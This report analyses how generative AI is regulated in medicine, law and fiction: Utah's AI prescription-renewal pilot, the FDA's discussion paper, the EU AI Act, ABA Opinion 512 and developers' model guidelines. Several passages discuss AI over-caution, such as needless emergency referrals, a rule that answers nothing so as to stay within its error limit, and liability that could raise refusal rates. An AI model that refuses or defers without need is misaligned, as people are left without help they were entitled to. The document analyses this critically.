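The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. According to Medical Economics (2026), it also excludes new diagnoses and drugs that need regular lab tests, and the AI has to refer a patient to a doctor if it detects worrying symptoms or a possible drug interaction. TechTarget reports that the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If ordinary code enforces the drug list and the renewal periods, they are hard constraints, and the chatbot cannot supply an opioid whatever a patient tells it.

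Deciding whether a patient should keep taking a listed drug is harder to constrain. The Insider reports that the list includes blood thinners, which are dangerous for people with stomach ulcers. If a patient on a blood thinner mentions only that "my stomach has been off lately", the chatbot has to recognise this as a possible sign of bleeding and ask more questions, which a list of drugs can't ensure.

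Doctors review the early renewals before the system runs alone. Becker's Hospital Review gives the threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as the first 250 patients. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected these reviews to end soon.

Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 65 renewals that a doctor would have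 held back and 87 unnecessary referrals.

The doctors sometimes disagreed with each other. According to a review that Human Progress quotes, at least one of two reviewers accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. If 91% is the reviewers' average acceptance rate, both accepted about 85% of renewals and they disagreed on another 12%. Part of the AI's apparent error rate is therefore disagreement among doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

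### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the pilot because automatic renewal could miss side effects and drug interactions. Alan Smith, the board's head, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect replied that the board had no say. The five people overseeing the pilot are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and physician oversight.

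Utah kept the pilot running but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Zach Boyd, head of the state's AI office, responded to the criticism by saying the system was, if anything, too cautious. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the office to require changes if it observes risks.

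The board's concern applies even when the AI's decision is right on the facts it has. A doctor who prescribed a drug and plans to stop it may not learn that the chatbot has renewed it, because Doctronic relies on patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company does send the renewal to a national database that other clinics' software can read.

A later pilot suggests that the state took some of the criticism seriously. Nolla Health, whose app has prescribed eight acne creams and gels since October 2026, met the licensing board before it received approval. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them, the next 400 patients' within about a week afterwards, and then at least 10% once a month. A physician chosen by the board oversees these reviews. The drugs' usual side effects are redness and dryness.

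### Agreement with doctors and the health of patients

A review of 250 prescriptions can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. By the formula Cheng and colleagues use, if one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, there is a 78% chance that the 250 would include no such case. Even if none of the 250 caused harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Spot checks of 10% after that would find rare errors only slowly, and a reviewer who sees only the chatbot's summary cannot find a symptom the chatbot failed to ask about.

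Agreement with a doctor also doesn't show that patients do well. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may have a stroke, so a chatbot that makes some mistakes could still do more good than a system that is often too slow. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the chatbot and count strokes, bleeds and missed doses. A study of UpDoc would have to compare blood sugar levels and dangerous lows, using the same version of the software that patients use. For scribes, researchers would have to follow uncorrected errors into later care and find out how often another doctor acted on them.

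## Why no single framework covers medicine, law and creative work

Regulators, professional bodies and AI developers have all published expectations for generative AI. The FDA is mainly concerned with patients who act on a wrong answer, while the American Bar Association is mainly concerned with lawyers who fail to check the output. Anthropic and OpenAI write guidelines for models that doctors, lawyers and novelists all use. Their documents show which requirements the three fields could share and which they could not.

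### The FDA's discussion paper on medical devices

The most detailed of these documents is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA centre responsible for the paper, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the key guidance only years later.

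Testers of ordinary medical software run it on a representative sample of inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. But a chatbot accepts any sentence a patient can type, and the FDA thinks that range may be "too large for such testing to be practical", according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency had already noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that developers may intend such products to give different outputs for the same input.

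The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and it has four positions:

1. Information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. Information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a clinician's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A tool that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on both axes. A tool that tells someone whether their chest pain needs a hospital ranks high on this one, even though it only gives information. A tool that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without a doctor.

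A company would find it hard to move its product down the scale through wording alone. A line such as "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. The FDA would judge the whole conversation, because a chat can begin with general facts and end with an instruction. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency may rank measurements and laboratory tests higher because users often can't check the basis for them, which would make poor verifiability a risk in itself.

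Excessive caution is also a flaw in a device. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to an app and 50 of them are having a heart attack. An app that sends all 1,000 to an emergency department misses nobody, but it sends 950 people who didn't need to go, and some of them will delay care for the 50.

### Testing a device like a doctor

Examiners test a medical student's knowledge and reasoning rather than every case the student will meet, then supervise the student's practice. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative devices, starting with benchmarking outside the clinic. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten elements, from which testers would choose according to a device's purpose and risk.

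| Group | Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Speed of escalation, and both too much and too little of it |
| Safety | Staying within the device's purpose | Resistance to manipulation; refusing too often also fails |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
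| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Complete lists of possible diagnoses, follow-up questions |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, users' over-reliance on the device |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewordings, changes in the order of information |
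| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting within limits | Human approval before steps that can't be undone |

The list requires both consistency across rewordings and a complete set of possible diagnoses, which are compatible. A device must also defer when it is unsure, but it fails if it defers too often. A statistical release rule that stays within its error limit by answering nothing, as happened in several of Khosravi and Huo's tests, would do badly by that standard.

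The FDA's paper contains no pass marks. In Yeh and colleagues' repeated questions about kidney drugs, the most consistent model gave matching answers for 89% of patients. The relevant element of the FDA's paper describes how to run such a test but gives no basis for deciding whether 89% is good enough. Lenz (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a written design requirement, but the FDA has not discussed how to write one for a product whose output is meant to vary. Lenz thinks it should have done so before discussing risk and testing methods.

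The second stage is clinical confirmation. Its five methods, in rising order of rigour, are testing on past patients' data, running the device silently alongside real care, holding conversations with trained actors, having clinicians judge real cases, and following patients forward in time. Not every device would need the last method.

For tasks with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). Either comparison can mislead. A device that chooses well in 80% of cases matches doctors who do the same, even if its mistakes are deadly and theirs are mild. If a panel splits three to two between reasonable treatments, scoring against the majority counts the minority's choice as an error, and training a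 device to pass would remove that choice from its answers.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, strongly favours this trade-off because a study before launch tests only one version of a device. Lenz notes that the agency has offered it before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

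### What the comments say

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health providers and device companies.

Companies mostly want clearer boundaries between categories. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but doubts that two reviewers would place the same device at the same point. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that sharp steps between categories would tempt manufacturers to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk.

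The Chamber also rejects the term "competence". It wants separate tests for each task, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an emergency, because passing a general test could suggest that a device has a doctor's all-round ability. The legal and medical evidence supports this objection, since it shows that a model can do one step well and the next badly. For example, one model translated a cancer guideline mostly correctly but missed facts in the patient's record. But testers can report the FDA's ten elements separately, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

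Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight based on risk. In November its delegates also adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable if a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also calls for protecting doctors who ignore an AI tool's advice.

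The AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility more finely, assigning accountability by who has authority and control, who knows about the risk, and who could have prevented the harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Under that test, a hospital that switched off a safety check would share the blame with the AI's maker.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do today. Lenz thinks the testing proposals fit existing processes and that only the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA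 and the federal office for health information technology, and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Covington notes that the FDA has not even said which generative tools count as medical devices.

### The EU AI Act: the same tool for a judge and a lawyer

The European Union's AI Act covers many fields in one law and sorts systems by use. Software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, or if courts use it to research the law or apply the law to the facts of a case. The same legal tool could fall outside that category when a private lawyer uses it, presumably because a judge and an opponent will test the lawyer's work, whereas a judge's errors bind people.

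Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout a product's life, keep logs, and design the product so that a person can override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, and consistent performance over time. Like the FDA's paper, the Act doesn't set a number for either, so technical standards have to supply them.

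None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as the judge's tool, and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The Act requires almost nothing of fiction, mainly that people know when material is artificial. Even for deepfakes, which imitate real people or events, an obviously creative or satirical work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. No article requires a story to be accurate or a novelist's software to be consistent.

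### Rules for the lawyer instead of the tool

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional duties to lawyers who use generative AI and, unlike the FDA, sets no standard for the software. Lawyers must understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' secrets, supervise their staff's use of it, and charge only for the hours they work. They also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard line in the contract is not enough. The opinion is advisory, and each state writes its own binding rules.

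How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion suggests that generating ideas may need less checking, which makes sense when the output is a list of possible arguments rather than a citation. It also suggests that tools built for lawyers may need less checking, but this is harder to defend because such tools often hallucinated in the Stanford audit.

In another of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate, they would not necessarily have to read every contract. But if the test covers 50 contracts and all 50 summaries are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5.8% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.058)^50 is about 0.05. At that rate, about 58 of the next 1,000 summaries would be wrong. The lawyer might accept this for a first survey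 of the files, but not for a clause that could decide a lawsuit.

Newer court rules, such as Florida's duty to verify cited authorities, remove some of the flexibility because they apply regardless of which tool a lawyer used or how well it tested. Checking a citation is quick, so this rule adds little work, but requiring lawyers to verify every factual inference in a summary would cancel the benefit of using AI.

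### Developers' rules for every use at once

Anthropic and OpenAI can't know in advance whether their models will be asked to draft a discharge letter or a villain's speech, so they write general rules and let others adjust the defaults.

Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses in training, Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behavior. Within them, a business that builds on Claude can restrict it to certain tasks, give it a different persona or change its defaults, and users can make further changes within the business's limits. For instance, a user can ask for harsh feedback, or ask the model to stop recommending professional help when discussing personal difficulties, provided there are no signs of danger. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar order of authority, with the company's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. By default,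 OpenAI's models should give people information about medical, legal and financial matters without presenting it as a professional's definitive advice.

Both companies, like the FDA, count needless refusal as a downside. Anthropic's constitution also separates sincere statements from other writing, which the FDA and the bar don't need to do. Its honesty rules cover only sincere statements, so a persuasive essay a user requests, or a lie told by a character in a story, doesn't break them. The same model can then write a fraudster's dialogue and answer a question about fraud truthfully.

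These rules shape behaviour through training, so they are soft constraints. Even the few absolute prohibitions that Anthropic calls hard constraints are soft in this sense, unless separate software also enforces them. A hospital can adjust the defaults to make an assistant more formal or keep it on one subject, but this does not ensure that the doses it gives are correct.

### Three fields side by side

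| | Medicine | Law | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as valid | Fits the patient's facts and accepted care; several treatments may qualify | Real authority that supports the statement; arguments that are at least not frivolous | Whatever works for the piece and its readers |
| Who can check it | Code for dose limits, a clinician for the rest; some answers only time can check | Opponents, judges, anyone with a case database | Editors and readers, who often disagree |
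| Tolerated variation | None in a dose; some in explanations and in choices between acceptable treatments | None in a quotation; wide in arguments | Wide, and repetition is often the fault |
| Who answers for errors | The clinician and hospital, with growing pressure on the maker | The lawyer who signs | The writer, mostly through readers' opinions |
| Cost of refusing | Delayed care, sometimes severe | A missed argument or deadline | A lost idea or some wasted time |

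Requirements also vary within each field. A novel about a real politician can lead to a libel suit, so some of its sentences need legal review. A historical novelist wants the right year for a battle. In medicine, a support group's welcome message has more in common with fiction than with a prescription. The requirements apply to parts of a text, and the field only indicates which kinds of parts are likely to be common.

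### One adjustable setting

The simplest proposal is a single control that runs from strict to free, which a hospital would set near strict and a novelist near free. Mohsin and colleagues' weighted sum of accuracy and creativity is a mathematical version of this. A single control would be easy to explain and audit, and it would fit the way developers already let businesses adjust defaults.

A single scale from strict to free works only if the rows of the table change together, and they don't. A doctor who asks for the possible causes of a fever and the dose of a drug to lower it needs wide coverage in the first half of the answer and no variation in the second. A strict setting would shorten the list to the common causes, a free one would let the dose vary, and one in the middle would make both halves worse than they need to be.

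Separate controls could work, with one for the variety of a list and another for the exactness of a dose, but someone would have to define and measure each quality. A "dose accuracy" setting is meaningless without a source of correct doses, and once the system has one, the accuracy comes from the source rather than the setting. Single settings remain useful for qualities that are matters of degree, such as formality or length.

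### Shared machinery with different verifiers

A second proposal keeps the common parts of a system (the model, the search software, the decoder and the logs) and gives each field its own verifier. A hospital would check output with a dose table and a pharmacist, and a law firm would use a case database and a lawyer who reads the cases. Researchers have already tested similar systems for cancer guidelines and EU jurisdiction rules.

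Even the rule for withholding an answer can be shared. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W, and a refusal costs R. If the chance that the answer is right is p, answering costs (1 − p) × W on average. The system should answer only if this is less than R, which means

p > 1 − R/W

If a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. For a research lead that a lawyer will read anyway, a wrong answer might be four times as bad as a refusal, which gives a threshold of 75%. For a novelist who wants an opening line, a bad line might be only half as bad as no line. The threshold is then below zero, so the system should always answer.

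The formula also shows why liability matters to patients. A patient with no doctor nearby might ask whether to keep taking a blood pressure pill. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad for the patient as a refusal, an answer that is more than 90% likely to be right is worth having. A company that is liable for wrong answers but not for refusals might treat a wrong answer as 1,000 times as bad, and would refuse if the answer was less than 99.9% likely to be right. Moving all liability to vendors, as the AMA proposes for defective products, could therefore produce tools that refuse more often. It would also give vendors, who can fix the product, a strong reason to do so. The FDA's test for over-refusal would limit the increase in refusals if it had a pass mark.

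Fiction has no verifier. A judge model could score stories instead, but training and filtering on such scores tend to favour familiar writing, so it would be better to leave fiction mostly unchecked. The system also has to know which verifier to use. Someone may write, "My character takes 40 units of insulin and skips dinner. What happens to him?" The writer may be a novelist or a frightened relative. If the system applies the dose check, it may refuse to help with a novelist's murder plot. If it doesn't, it may give a casual answer to a real emergency. A business that offers only one service can choose the verifier in advance. A general chatbot has to guess, or write the scene and add a line on what to do if the person is real.

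### Separate licensing by use

The third proposal is to approve each use separately. The FDA already works this way. It says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and the approval for UpDoc covers only insulin. Utah's renewal pilot similarly allows only a fixed list of drugs. The advantage is that someone has to present evidence for a named task and answer for the result.

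Licensing an AI system for particular uses is different from licensing it as a doctor. A physician's licence is broad, and the profession trusts its members to recognise the limits of their competence. Models do not reliably detect their own limits, as the tests of citations with no right answer showed. The scholars whose work inspired the FDA's approach have proposed licences modelled on medical training, but the AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

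The main weakness of licensing is that the same general model remains available without a licence. A patient whose insulin app locks can ask an ordinary chatbot instead, and strict licensing could push more people to do so if it made approved products slow or expensive. The underlying model may also change after approval. The FDA has suggested voluntary files in which model developers would confidentially share information, including promises to announce updates, but it acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part. Requiring a licence to generate fiction would amount to prior censorship, and hardly anyone proposes it.

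In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that detailed rules covering every use of a general AI model will not work because one model can do so many things. Performance standards and liability normally leave companies more freedom, but they doubt that regulators could monitor and enforce them across so many uses. They favour management-based regulation, in which the law requires companies to look for their own risks, plan for them and keep the plans up to date. Regulators have used this approach successfully in other fields where companies' risks vary widely.

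Checking how a developer looks for risks is most sensible for a general chatbot, because a regulator can't list everything the chatbot might do. The argument for this approach is weakest for a narrow product. A company can have excellent risk procedures and still sell an insulin app that mishears numbers. Testers can measure that error directly, so a regulator that inspected only the paperwork would serve patients poorly.

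Licensing by use and separate verifiers therefore work better together than either does with a single setting. A licence can specify the checks a product must include, and the verifier's records can be used as evidence when the licence is due for renewal. Industry groups accept the need for different approaches even where they resist particular rules. In comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that no one approach suits every device, MedTech Dive reported.

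### When patients want different things

Even with separate rules for each field, the right answer can differ within a field. Suppose two 80-year-olds have the same heart condition and identical medical records. One wants to live as long as possible and would accept a risky operation, while the other mainly wants to stay out of hospital. The right recommendation differs for each of them. A test that counted the two answers as inconsistent would be wrong, because the patients' wishes are part of the question.

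Researchers study this problem as pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect differing values:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a particular point of view on request.
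- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in a certain population would.

For a patient's decision, the first two kinds of pluralism work best in sequence. The model lays out both options with their risks, asks what matters to the patient, and then explains which option fits. Distributional pluralism would be a mistake here. Suppose 70% of such patients prefer the operation and 30% don't. A model that recommended the operation to a random 70% of patients would match a patient's preference only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Recommending it to everyone would match 70%, and asking would usually do better than both. Distributional pluralism suits tasks such as predicting how a population would answer a survey. Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that standard alignment training can reduce it, consistent with the narrowing of answers in other experiments.

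Health seems to be a hard case for current methods. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built a test of about 13,100 value-laden health situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions. They tested eight models and found that existing techniques for pluralistic alignment did not accommodate differing health beliefs well.

A pluralistic model needs limits on which answers it presents as reasonable, and those limits have to come from the field. A patient with type 1 diabetes may refuse insulin, and a model should respect the refusal, but it should not list a herbal tea as a reasonable alternative. In medicine, guidelines and clinical evidence set most of the limits. In law, Rule 11 sets the outer limit, and the client chooses the aims of a case within it, so one tenant may want the stairs repaired quickly and another may want a ruling that helps every tenant in the city. Fiction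 has the loosest limits, because readers can stop reading a book they dislike.

Steering creates its own risk if a model guesses what someone values. A model that inferred from a patient's age or religion that she would not want surgery might never mention it. Asking her takes one more question, and software can store her answer with the date so she or her doctor can correct it later. Her answer should affect which treatment the model discusses first and how it explains the choice, but not the dose limits that the pharmacist's software sets.
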